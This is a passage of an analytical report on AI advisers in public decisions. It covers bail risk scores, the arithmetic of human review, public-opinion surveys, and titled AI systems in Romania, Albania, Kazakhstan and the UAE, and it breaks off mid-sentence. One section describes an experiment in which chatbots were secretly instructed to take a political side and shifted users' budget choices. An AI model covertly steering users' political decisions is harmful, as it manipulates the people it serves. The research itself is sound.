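Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk-scoring tool, on real defendants. It uses nine facts about a person's age, charges and criminal history to estimate how likely they are to miss court or be arrested again. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The court can then release the person without a deposit or require cash bail. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports that court commissioners had access to the assessment in half of initial appearances and did not have to follow it.

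Errors are hard to measure in such a trial because, if the court sets bail and a person stays in jail, nobody can observe whether they would have committed a crime if released. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) address this problem by using the random assignment, which makes the two groups of cases similar. Each group should therefore contain about the same share of people who would commit no crime if released. If the court released more of these people when it saw the score, it must have imposed needless bail on fewer of them. The comparison shows the difference in errors between the groups, but not the total number of errors.

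They applied the method to interim data from 1,891 cases. The person deciding, whom they call the judge, went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly reduce errors. The judge also didn't reliably override the tool in the right cases.

Replacing the judge with the formula would have led to more needless bail. So would replacing the judge with Llama 3, an open language model. The researchers gave Llama 3 only the facts about each defendant that went into the score, whereas a judge also takes part in the hearing. Llama 3 was released in 2024, so its performance is out of date.

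Whether a human or a formula is preferable also depends on how one weighs the different errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly preferable if needless bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. At some lower ratios the data were inconclusive, but they never showed the formula to be preferable. Choosing that ratio is a political decision, much like setting the weights in the benefit ranking.

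### When a person makes a good adviser worse

A simple calculation shows how much a human reviewer has to contribute. Suppose an AI adviser is right in 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases. An official reviews every recommendation, catches 30 per cent of the adviser's errors, and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its correct advice. Out of 1,000 cases:

- The adviser is right in 900. The official spoils 45 of these, leaving 855.
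- The adviser is wrong in 100. The official corrects 30 of these.
- Together they get 885 right, so their joint accuracy is 88.5 per cent.

The official has made the results slightly worse. Catching 45 errors would cancel out the 45 new mistakes, so oversight improves accuracy only if the official catches more than 45 per cent of errors. In general, if the adviser's accuracy is *p* and the official wrongly overrides a share *w* of correct advice, the official must catch more than *w* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) of the errors. This share rises quickly as the adviser improves:

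| Adviser's accuracy | Joint accuracy with the same official | Share of errors the official must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 20% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 45% |
| 95% | 91.75% | 95% |
| 99% | 94.35% | Impossible |

If an adviser is right 99 per cent of the time, rejecting 5 per cent of its good advice does more harm than catching all its errors would prevent.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, although they usually did better than people alone. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations tended to gain when people alone outperformed the AI and to lose when the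 AI alone outperformed people.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from this that better models may lead to worse outcomes, but that doesn't follow, because the meta-analysis compared each combination with the better partner, and this standard rises when the model improves. In the table, joint accuracy rises with every improvement in the adviser, even as the official falls further behind the adviser. A better adviser could make officials less attentive, but their attention would have to fall a lot to cancel out the improvement. If the adviser went from 80 to 90 per cent and the official's catch rate fell from 30 to 10 per cent, joint accuracy would still rise from 82 to 86.5 per cent.

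The calculation also suggests that officials should review some cases more closely than others. Suppose the 90 per cent adviser can mark the 200 cases where it is least certain, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. If the official reviews only those cases, with the same habits as before, he or she corrects 18 errors and spoils 7 good answers, which brings joint accuracy to 91.1 per cent. This works only if the adviser's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for cases in Dane County where showing the score would help. They recommended showing it only for people with several serious risk factors, which would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

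### Chatbots that take sides

The tests that found political slant in chatbots left open whether it affects users. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants proposed how to divide a city's spare money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, discussed their proposal with the chatbot, and then made a final decision.

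Participants tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own party. They did so although they were free to reject everything it wrote and had already committed to a budget. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less, but the relationship was weak. The experiment used a deliberately biased chatbot and members of the public, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much an ordinary model would influence an experienced minister. It shows that slanted advice can affect how people allocate money as well as their opinions.

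In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and disregarded the defendant's appeal to sympathy, as the law requires, while the judges were influenced by sympathy.

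This experiment tested only the model. A judge who received its advice might follow it, ignore it or look for better reasons to help a sympathetic defendant. The Dutch police experiment suggests that advice would have more influence if it confirmed the judge's first impression. Anyone who tested judges with such an adviser would also have to decide whether rejecting its advice out of sympathy was an error or an act of mercy.

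### Who gets the blame

Green objects to human oversight partly because people do it badly. He cites studies finding that people typically make the wrong choice about when to depart from an algorithm's advice, and that their overrides can add inconsistency and racial bias. His more serious objection is political. Requiring oversight can legitimise a flawed tool that legislators might otherwise have rejected, because the agency can point to its reviewers. When the tool causes harm, the agency can blame the person who should have caught the mistake.

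When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can be blamed even if they had little power to prevent the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, because they protect the system and the organisation behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Suppose a caseworker has two minutes to approve each AI recommendation and must explain every rejection to a supervisor. If a family wrongly loses its benefit, the caseworker may be blamed for signing the decision, although managers set the time limit and chose the software.

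People can also blame the system for a decision's outcome. *Computer Says No* (2021), on responsibility in organisations that use algorithms, explains that mental shortcuts make this easier. A caseworker may blame the software while the department blames the caseworker, and neither takes responsibility for fixing the problem.

Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of such arrangements *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing. They criticize how the phrase "human in the loop" is used. In early systems for controlling remote machines, sensors sent information to a human operator, who sent instructions back to the machine. An AI that recommends whether to grant a benefit has no such return path. The phrase can now describe an official who investigates every case or one who just clicks "approve", and they advise readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports the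 claim. They add that EU law gives agencies a reason to be vague, because some protections cover only decisions made solely by automated means.

The demand for evidence is reasonable, though changing the vocabulary would not improve a bad review process. A department could publish how many recommendations its officials reject and how often those rejections are correct. Auditors might plant errors to find inattentive officials, and the department could use the results to calculate the second figure.

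Human review can still work, despite Green's evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child abuse hotline where a software fault caused a tool to display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could judge the case using the caller's account and other information. A minister who has only the AI's summary of 4,000 consultation replies has nothing comparable. Oversight is more likely to work when the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks, so departments should give reviewers separate evidence as well as a right of veto.

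### Ways to improve human review

Training is the most common suggestion. The West Point results are encouraging, since cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to become cadets, so something other than training could explain the difference. The cadets were also not correspondingly more willing to accept good advice. A useful course would therefore have to teach officials when a particular adviser tends to fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends helping users form accurate expectations of a system and notes that their early experience strongly shapes later behaviour. An official who receives twenty correct recommendations at the start may stop looking for errors, so training should include realistic mistakes.

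Trainees also need to learn the results of their decisions. Participants in the Joint Research Centre study complained that they received no feedback, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Such feedback is easier to give on a judgment about a claimant's income than on a minister's choice between reforms.

**Making a first judgement before seeing the advice** prevents the AI from setting the starting point. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, in an experiment with 199 participants. Taken together, the three methods reduced overreliance on wrong advice compared with showing only a recommendation and an explanation. People who generally enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Participants disliked the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so busy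 officials might look for ways round such a system, for example by typing any answer to reveal the AI's.

Another risk is that writing down an intuition first could make officials defend it more stubbornly, since officers in the police experiment already favoured advice that matched theirs. The method probably suits a question with a checkable answer better than a policy choice in which the official has a strong party preference. Making a first proposal also did not protect the participants who divided the city budget from a slanted chatbot. Even so, a written first judgement would give a department a record it otherwise lacks of how far the advice moved the official.

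**Required reasons** rely on people taking more care when they may have to defend a decision. *Computer Says No* describes research in which people who felt accountable examined their decisions more thoroughly and used more information, which reduced automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites evidence that social accountability reduces this bias, and that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance. An agency that demands reasons without allowing time to think of them could therefore increase the overreliance it is trying to reduce.

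Requiring a written reason is also only a rough substitute for accountability. It works only if the official expects that someone will read the reason and might object. If a language model writes it, the official can meet the requirement without thinking about the case. Supervisors could ask some officials to defend a decision in person, which would require them to know the case.

**Institutional review** examines the system and its overall results as well as individual decisions. The Joint Research Centre study offers some evidence for such review. Telling professionals that the generic model could discriminate did not stop its bias from affecting their choices, but replacing it with the fair model changed the results for men and women. The remaining bias over nationality shows why testing the software is not enough. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring overrides and the combined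 decisions of people and AI to find biases that either may introduce.

This is close to Green's proposal that agencies should have to show that human checks work before adopting a tool. Such a review could also detect the change in priorities that Green and Chen found, which no caseworker could notice in a single file. A department could randomly withhold the adviser in some cases, as Dane County did, and compare the results. Someone still has to read the individual files. Institutional review also depends on the institution wanting to find problems in a system it has already paid for.

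### What human review is for besides accuracy

Human review can be worth a small daily loss of accuracy if it protects against a rare failure, provided that officials have the authority to stop the system and enough practice to take over. An official who catches 30 per cent of an adviser's errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its good advice lowers accuracy from 90 to 88.5 per cent. If only accuracy mattered and the adviser stayed equally reliable, the official should stop reviewing it. But if a faulty data feed cut the adviser's accuracy to 40 per cent overnight, the same official would raise the result to 56 per cent. More usefully, the official might notice that something had gone wrong and stop the system.

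The calculation also gives every error equal weight. The official corrects 30 errors and introduces 45, but most people would accept that if the corrected errors would have left people homeless and the new ones delay a payment by a week. To know whether its officials achieve this, a department has to examine the cases as well as count them.

Human review serves some purposes that error rates don't measure. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the EU's AI Act, treats fairness as including accountability and empathy as well as freedom from bias. A claimant may want to explain an unusual situation to someone who can understand it and has the power to change the decision. A reviewer can respond to that situation even when the AI's recommendation was correct under the rules, for example by granting a discretionary payment or reporting that the rule is unjust. An official who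 can only approve or reject the AI's answer can't do either.

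## Surveys of what citizens will accept

The public may not want AI involved even if officials check its advice carefully. Researchers have asked people about this in three ways.

In an *opinion poll*, researchers ask everyone the same question and count the answers. With a good sample, a poll can show how many people hold a view, but small changes in the question's wording can change the result a lot. In a *survey experiment*, researchers give people different versions of a text, for example one in which a minister chooses a benefit reform and one in which an AI does. Because the versions are assigned randomly, a clear difference in the ratings comes from the text.

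In a *conjoint study*, people choose between invented arrangements that differ at random in many features at once, such as who decides, how accurate the system is and whether claimants can appeal. If, for example, people choose arrangements with an appeal 58 per cent of the time and arrangements without one 42 per cent of the time, an appeal raises an arrangement's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points, averaged over all the other features.

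### Two results from before chatbots

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an April 2019 experiment in which 572 members of a German online panel each read one of three descriptions of how the European Union's annual budget is set. In the first, EU politicians decide, as they do now. In the second, an AI system decides alone. In the third, an AI adviser proposes a budget for politicians to pass. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending and rated the process they had read about on five-point scales.

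| What people rated | AI adviser, compared with politicians alone | AI alone, compared with politicians alone |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy: citizens' say in the decision | 0.26 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Throughput legitimacy: a fair and appropriate process | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |
| Output legitimacy: reaching the EU's goals | No clear difference | 0.22 lower |
| Output legitimacy: accepting the decision | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |

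People objected much less to an AI that advised politicians than to an AI that decided alone, but they still felt they had less say than when politicians decided without AI. Their sense of having a say, or input legitimacy, was already low for politicians alone, at 1.9 out of 5. Starke and Lünich had expected AI to improve the ratings for output, but it didn't. The panel's members are volunteers and 59 per cent of this sample had a higher education, so the exact sizes of the effects may not hold for the general public.

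A 2021 poll seems to point the other way. IE University in Spain reported that 51 per cent of Europeans supported giving parliamentary seats to algorithms. According to NBC Washington, respondents were asked how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Mobiinside puts support at 66 per cent in Spain, 59 per cent in Italy and 56 per cent in Estonia. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports majorities against the idea in the UK (69 per cent), the Netherlands (56 per cent) and Germany (54 per cent). Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60 per cent of Americans against.

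The question combines two proposals, so someone who just wants fewer politicians could say yes without caring much about the AI. Most MPs would also still be human, although the university's headline was about replacing "national MPs with robots". The poll had 2,769 respondents in 11 countries, or about 250 per country. That gives each national figure a margin of error of roughly six points, so German opinion may have been evenly split. The British answers, 31 per cent for and 69 per cent against, add up to 100, so they include no separate share for undecided people.

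Two years earlier, IE University had asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and one in four was in favour (*One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, 2019). The figure then doubled. Opinion may have shifted during the pandemic, but the change in the question is a likelier explanation.

### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

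Newer polls more often cover AI that governments might really use. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that, on average across its members, more people were confident of better-tailored services (43 per cent) and lower costs (42 per cent) than of fair treatment (35 per cent) and openness about where agencies use AI (34 per cent). People were almost evenly divided on whether humans would keep the final say in critical areas, with 37 per cent confident and 36 per cent not. Another 35 per cent had no confidence in any of the six outcomes. Estonia, where most people had backed algorithms in parliament in 2021, was among the countries where over 40 per cent had low confidence.

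*Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites an August 2025 survey in which just 29 per cent of Britons trusted their government to use AI accurately and fairly. The figure appears to come from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025), which asked 3,308 adults whether they trusted the government to use AI "to complete some of its tasks", without mentioning accuracy or fairness. While 29 per cent agreed, 43 per cent disagreed and 27 per cent did neither. The actual wording makes the result look worse for the government, because it asked about only some tasks and set no standard for how well they should be done. The ONS selects its sample at random, which makes its figures more reliable than those from panels that people choose to join.

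Other British polls have found similar caution. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that 40 per cent of UK adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41 per cent thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there.

Citizens may resist AI in parliaments more than in government departments. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024. They asked about AI "supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and about "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". Almost half of the British respondents did not support the first use at all, although the question's wording implied that it would improve decisions. Nearly four in five completely rejected the second. Japanese respondents were less hostile to both, but most opposed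 handing decisions over to AI or robots.

In the ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's online discussions about AI, with 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions than elected representatives. But when the project asked how people would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI that decides for them. About half chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Many people therefore seem to agree with Estlund that knowing better doesn't entitle anyone to rule. However, only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to decide for them, so people were partly objecting to having anyone else make their decisions.

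These figures do not represent the world's population, because participants came from an online panel and two-thirds were under 35. Agnew, the project's research director, gives almost the same figure, 37 per cent, for a comparison with government representatives. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its year, gives 58 per cent for a comparison with local elected representatives. The word "local" is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the lower figure is safer to use.

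### What raises acceptance, and by how much

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react to the benefits and drawbacks of government AI by having 1,198 UK adults read short texts about tax administration, welfare claims and bail. Some texts described human officials doing the work, and others described an AI doing it with clear benefits. A third set described the benefits but added a warning that people couldn't see how the AI reached its decisions, that they might be unable to challenge those decisions, or that the state would come to depend on the AI.

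When the text mentioned only benefits, trust in government was half a point higher than with human officials, but people felt less in control. When the text included any of the warnings, trust was lower than with human officials, and 66 to 71 per cent of people wanted the state to use less AI.

The table compares these effects with results from the other surveys.

| Feature | Comparison | Result |
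|---|---|---|
| Human final say | AI that helps members of parliament, against AI or robots that decide for them (Pickering and colleagues) | Support of 2.12 against 1.40 out of 5 in the UK, and 2.48 against 2.21 in Japan |
| Human final say | Politicians pass an AI's budget, against AI deciding alone (Starke and Lünich) | Acceptance of the decision 0.37 points higher out of 5 |
| Low stakes | AI that updates train timetables, against AI that reviews who may hold a driving licence (ONS) | 68 per cent comfortable, against 24 per cent |
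| Explanation | AI with benefits only, against the same AI with a warning about opacity (Wuttke and colleagues) | Feeling of lost control about 4.5 against 5.4 out of 7 |
| Appeal | AI with benefits only, against the same AI with a warning that decisions are hard to challenge (Wuttke and colleagues) | Feeling of lost control about 4.5 against 5.4 out of 7 |

The surveys use different scales, so their results can't show which feature matters most. Some comparisons also vary more than one feature. A licence review has higher stakes than a timetable, but it also judges an individual, and people may object to that more than to the stakes. The word "robots" may also have put off some of the people Pickering and colleagues asked.

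Several other polls broadly fit the same pattern. In a December 2025 YouGov poll, 72 per cent of Britons said they would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational "AI divide"* describes another IE University poll, in which 79 per cent of Europeans were comfortable with AI that helps people find jobs and 77 per cent with AI that improves city traffic. In the Collective Intelligence Project's ninth round, 70.6 per cent said that even if AI decided more accurately than humans, it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent said the same about deciding the rules everyone lives under.

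Advice on policy is harder to classify, because the subject may be serious while the AI's role is limited. In the ONS survey, 51 per cent were comfortable with AI that analyses public transport data to inform policy, 36 percentage points more than were comfortable with AI that manages air traffic. Respondents may, however, have pictured a spreadsheet rather than a chatbot that ranks reforms.

The experiment by Wuttke and colleagues shows how much trust falls when people are told that a safeguard is missing. Adding a safeguard may raise trust by less, since people who read only about the benefits may have assumed that they could appeal. No participants read about human officials whose decisions were secret or hard to challenge. Such a text would probably have lowered trust too, so some of the effect may have little to do with AI.

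Conjoint studies can test safeguards more directly. Pickering and colleagues describe one by Horvath and colleagues (2023), in which Britons were more supportive of AI-based public services that were highly accurate and transparent and had an accessible way to appeal. Support fell when private companies were involved or data-sharing was opaque. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint study of attitudes to regulation, conducted in December 2025 in seven countries, including China, India and the United States. People generally preferred safety to innovation, and public governance to self-regulation by companies. Public control of an AI adviser, as well as a right of appeal, might therefore help a government win support for it.

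### Does distrust of politicians help AI?

The IE poll could be read as a protest against politicians. Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, found that about 12 per cent of citizens in nine European democracies had a technocratic outlook, which combines a preference for experts with a dislike of politics. The share was higher in Southern and Eastern Europe, which may help explain the Spanish and Italian answers in the IE poll.

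But these people wanted human experts, and disliking politics doesn't necessarily make people favour AI. In a German survey, König found that populists, who also dislike politics, opposed AI in political decisions. Acceptance was higher among people who thought any method was fine if it satisfied people's preferences. König also cites work by Bertsou suggesting that citizens want experts to help design and carry out policies but not to decide them, a role close to that of an AI adviser.

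People who distrust the government also tend to distrust its AI. In the OECD survey, individuals who trusted public institutions were more optimistic about government AI, although high-trust countries weren't consistently more optimistic than others. In the UK, Pickering and colleagues found that support for AI that helps members of parliament was 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale for each extra point of trust in government on a seven-point scale. The difference between the least and most trusting people would be 0.6 points, but it halves after allowing for their attitudes to AI in general.

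Distrust of government didn't increase support for replacing politicians with AI either. In the UK, trust in government made no clear difference, and in Japan, people who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI decide. *Ad Machina*, a study of American voters, hypothesizes that people prefer their own party's politicians to AI, but prefer AI to the other party's politicians. If so, a voter's support for AI could change after an election.

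The supplier also affects trust. Agnew reports that 15.5 per cent of people distrusted AI chatbots, while 36.9 per cent distrusted the companies that make them. Someone who likes using a chatbot at home may still object to a minister using the same company's product.

### Public acceptance and legitimacy

People can reject a good system or accept a bad one. Everyone in the EU budget experiment saw the same budget, but those who read that an AI would set it alone expected it to achieve less. Starke and Lünich conclude that even a fair and transparent system with good results may fail to win acceptance. In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, a favourable description of an imaginary system raised trust in the real government, although the government had done nothing to earn it. A department could use such findings to improve its publicity without making it any easier for people to appeal its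 decisions.

An average can also hide the views of the people most at risk. In the OECD survey, 40 per cent of those who feared discrimination had no confidence in any of the six outcomes, compared with 35 per cent overall. If a risk score wrongly flags migrants, approval from people it will never flag does little to justify using it.

A favourable poll doesn't give a government the authority to use an AI adviser, because respondents haven't heard the opposing arguments and can't hold anyone to the conditions they had in mind when they answered. Public acceptance still matters for compliance, and people may be right to think that an AI adviser reduces their say.

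### From survey answers to real cases

Most of these surveys ask people about systems they have to imagine. The OECD found that only 40 per cent of people thought they understood AI well enough to explain it to others, and it warns against treating their answers as fully informed, stable opinions.

Real votes on AI in government are rare. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, voters could support an "AI mayor" in more than one election. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that support fell after the first attempt. The poll findings on AI in parliament would have predicted this poorly, though this is only one city and voters may have been judging the campaign as much as the idea.

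Wuttke and colleagues expect opinion to turn against government AI as people become familiar with it. They call this "failure by success", because early improvements in services would encourage governments to use AI more widely, and people would then notice its drawbacks. Their experiment simulated that last step by telling people about the drawbacks, so it can't show whether years of using such services would have the same effect.

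Direct experience of AI may change opinions less than expected. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Margalit and Raviv in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss". Weeks later, the experience had barely changed their views on AI in government decisions, whereas factual information could change views significantly. News of a scandal might therefore affect opinion more than years of routine use. But taking orders from an AI boss is much less serious than losing a benefit because of an AI's advice, so the result may not apply to such losses.

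A department could learn more by offering claimants a real choice, such as a decision in two weeks with AI advice or in six weeks without it. Many people who need the money would probably choose the faster decision, even if they thought the slower one was fairer. The department would also have to ask why they chose it, and ask again after they received the decision.

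## Governments that already use AI as an adviser

Four countries have given AI systems formal titles. Romania had an AI honorary adviser, Albania has an AI minister, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund lists an AI on its board, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has approved a group of AI advisers for its Cabinet. Elsewhere, parliaments, drafting offices and ministers use AI for similar work without giving it a title.

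Most of the information about the four titled systems comes from the governments that launched them. Their announcements show which legal form each government chose and how it wanted people to see the system. They are poor evidence of the system's influence on decisions, because outsiders can't tell what the same ministers would have decided without it. Governments also have little reason to report that a minister ignored the AI or that the AI made a mistake.

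### Romania's Ion

In March 2023, Nicolae Ciucă, then prime minister of Romania, presented an AI system called Ion as an honorary adviser to the government, a title that carried no legal power. Romanian researchers designed Ion to collect what people wrote on social media and on a dedicated website, find the main themes and pass them to ministers. This would put it on step 2 of the scale of authority, where a system summarises.

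Organised campaigns could distort Ion's summaries, just as they can distort an online consultation. But Romanian ministers answer to an elected parliament, whose members also bring them complaints from constituents, and ministers could compare the summaries with those complaints.

Ciucă left office three months later, when a coalition partner took over as prime minister under an earlier agreement. There is little public evidence of the summaries or of any decision they influenced. A government can easily drop an adviser that has a title but no duties, and voters then have no way to judge whether it was useful.

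### Albania's Diella

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that guided people through Albania's online public services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister of state for artificial intelligence and planned to gradually hand it decisions on public contracts. DW reports that he promised tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

Diella has less legal standing than the title of minister suggests. Under Albania's constitution, only people eligible for election to parliament can become ministers. The president's decree avoided this restriction by making Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. A human therefore holds whatever power comes with the post, and parliament can question him about it.

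Parliament had little chance to do so at the start. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that opposition members banged their desks and shouted during Rama's presentation until the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes. The Socialist majority then approved the new government without the usual exchange between the parties. The opposition Democratic Party said it would take the decree to the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. The court does not appear to have ruled on it.

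Diella would be on step 5 if it picked the winners of tenders, or on step 4 if officials had a few days to object, but nothing public shows that it picks them. In August 2026, almost a year after the appointment, IntelliNews reported that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, although it had promised that the system's decisions would be auditable. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that he saw no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. In November 2026 its avatar presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *“Më pak burokraci”- Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve*, but presenting a policy is a spokesperson's job. Rama now describes Diella as a servant that takes on part of the administration's work, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Rama*.

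The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with Microsoft. AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister, as Anliker points out in an article for a Swiss newspaper, so Diella has no independence from the government whose contracts it is supposed to keep free of corruption.

AKSHI is also at the centre of a corruption case. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that anti-corruption prosecutors obtained measures against eight people in December 2025, including the agency's director and deputy director. The prosecutors allege that officials rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Tirana Times (2026) reports that on 26 August 2026 police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the group. The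 accused had not been indicted when IntelliNews wrote about the case that month. Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders.

The allegations would matter for the plan even if nobody ever tampered with Diella. Corruption in public contracts often starts before any company bids. If an official writes a specification that demands a certificate only one company holds, an AI could compare all the bids impartially and still choose the favoured company. To prevent this, somebody independent has to check on whoever writes the criteria.

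Some of the damaging stories about Diella are false. Tirana Times traced a false report that Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites, published at least five times, weeks before prosecutors announced the real case against AKSHI.

Rama has since become much more cautious about what an AI minister can be. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports his speech to the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026, in which he said that no machine has democratic legitimacy. He argued that every decision affecting the public must be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held accountable for it.

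This principle conflicts with the original promise that Diella would stop corruption by taking tenders out of officials' hands. A named person who really answers for a contract must be free to reject Diella's choice, and a corrupt official could abuse that freedom. An adviser could still help if officials had to publish its ranking and explain every departure from it. Journalists and auditors could then see if a minister kept awarding contracts to the company ranked fourth. This would be a more modest reform than the one promised, and Albania could adopt it without giving software the title of minister.

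Rama also announced in October 2025 that Diella would have 83 "children", AI assistants for the Socialist members of the 140-member parliament. Bresciani and Palmirani argued that opposition parties need fair access to a parliament's AI tools. Rama's plan would equip only the governing party. Its members are supposed to hold Rama to account for Diella, but the opposition parties have the strongest motive to do so.

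### Kazakhstan's SKAI

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, holds many of the country's state companies. In October 2025 it presented the AI system SKAI to the president as a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights, according to the fund's *First in the Region* (2025). SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM and analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other records.

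The fund counts SKAI as a director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists seven people and SKAI as the board's eight members. It also lists four independent directors, all of them human, so the fund doesn't count SKAI as independent under its governance rules. SKAI joined on 26 September 2025, the day after a human director's term ended.

It is much less clear whether its vote has legal effect. The fund has not explained what legal basis allows software to vote, and Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* says SKAI took part in six board meetings but doesn't mention any votes. SKAI's vote would matter only when the result is close. If all seven people vote, SKAI could affect the outcome only if they split 4 to 3, by joining the smaller side and producing a tie. Many boards let the chair break a tie. If this one does, the most SKAI could do is hand the decision to its chair, Prime Minister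 Olzhas Bektenov. If a motion ever passed because of SKAI's vote, a court might have to decide whether software can be a director at all.

The account of SKAI's first meeting describes something closer to a briefing. According to Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI supplied figures showing that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 per cent in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. That calculation is correct. The account also gives 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for the first nine months of 2025, and 414 contracts with 516 producers for the same months of 2024. The 2024 figures look wrong, because 516 producers can't have had only 414 contracts between them unless many shared one. The mistake could be SKAI's, or it could have come from writing or translating the press release.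 Nobody corrected it before publication, and a director who relied on it would have seen a seventeenfold rise in contracts that may never have happened.

SKAI is not well placed to oversee the fund either. A board is supposed to check the managers, but the fund develops SKAI, so the managers can influence one of the directors who check them. The fund plans to merge its AI assistants for procurement, finance, investment and other areas into a single SKAI assistant. If SKAI uses the same software in its role as a board member, it may repeat the errors in the reports it reviews. SKAI also runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. Human directors must declare conflicts of interest and abstain from voting when they have one. The fund has not said whether a decision about Kazakhtelecom would count as a conflict for SKAI.

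As the fund's only shareholder, the government chooses its directors and would decide whether to remove SKAI. Voters have little power over the government. Kazakhstan holds elections, but international observers have repeatedly found that they lack real competition.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has gone furthest in making AI part of a cabinet's work. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced in June 2025 that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* reports that the system would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse their decisions immediately and give technical advice.

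Whether it took up those seats on time is unclear. In April 2026 the government renamed the Ministerial Development Council as the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* describes this as part of a plan to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, "for more autonomous execution and decision-making". The council reviews policies and draft laws, makes recommendations to the Cabinet and supervises the spread of AI through the government. It is therefore responsible for both promoting AI and reviewing policies that AI may have helped to write.

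On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved a system called the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* gives the most detailed account. The system consists of 32 specialised AI advisers, which do four kinds of work:

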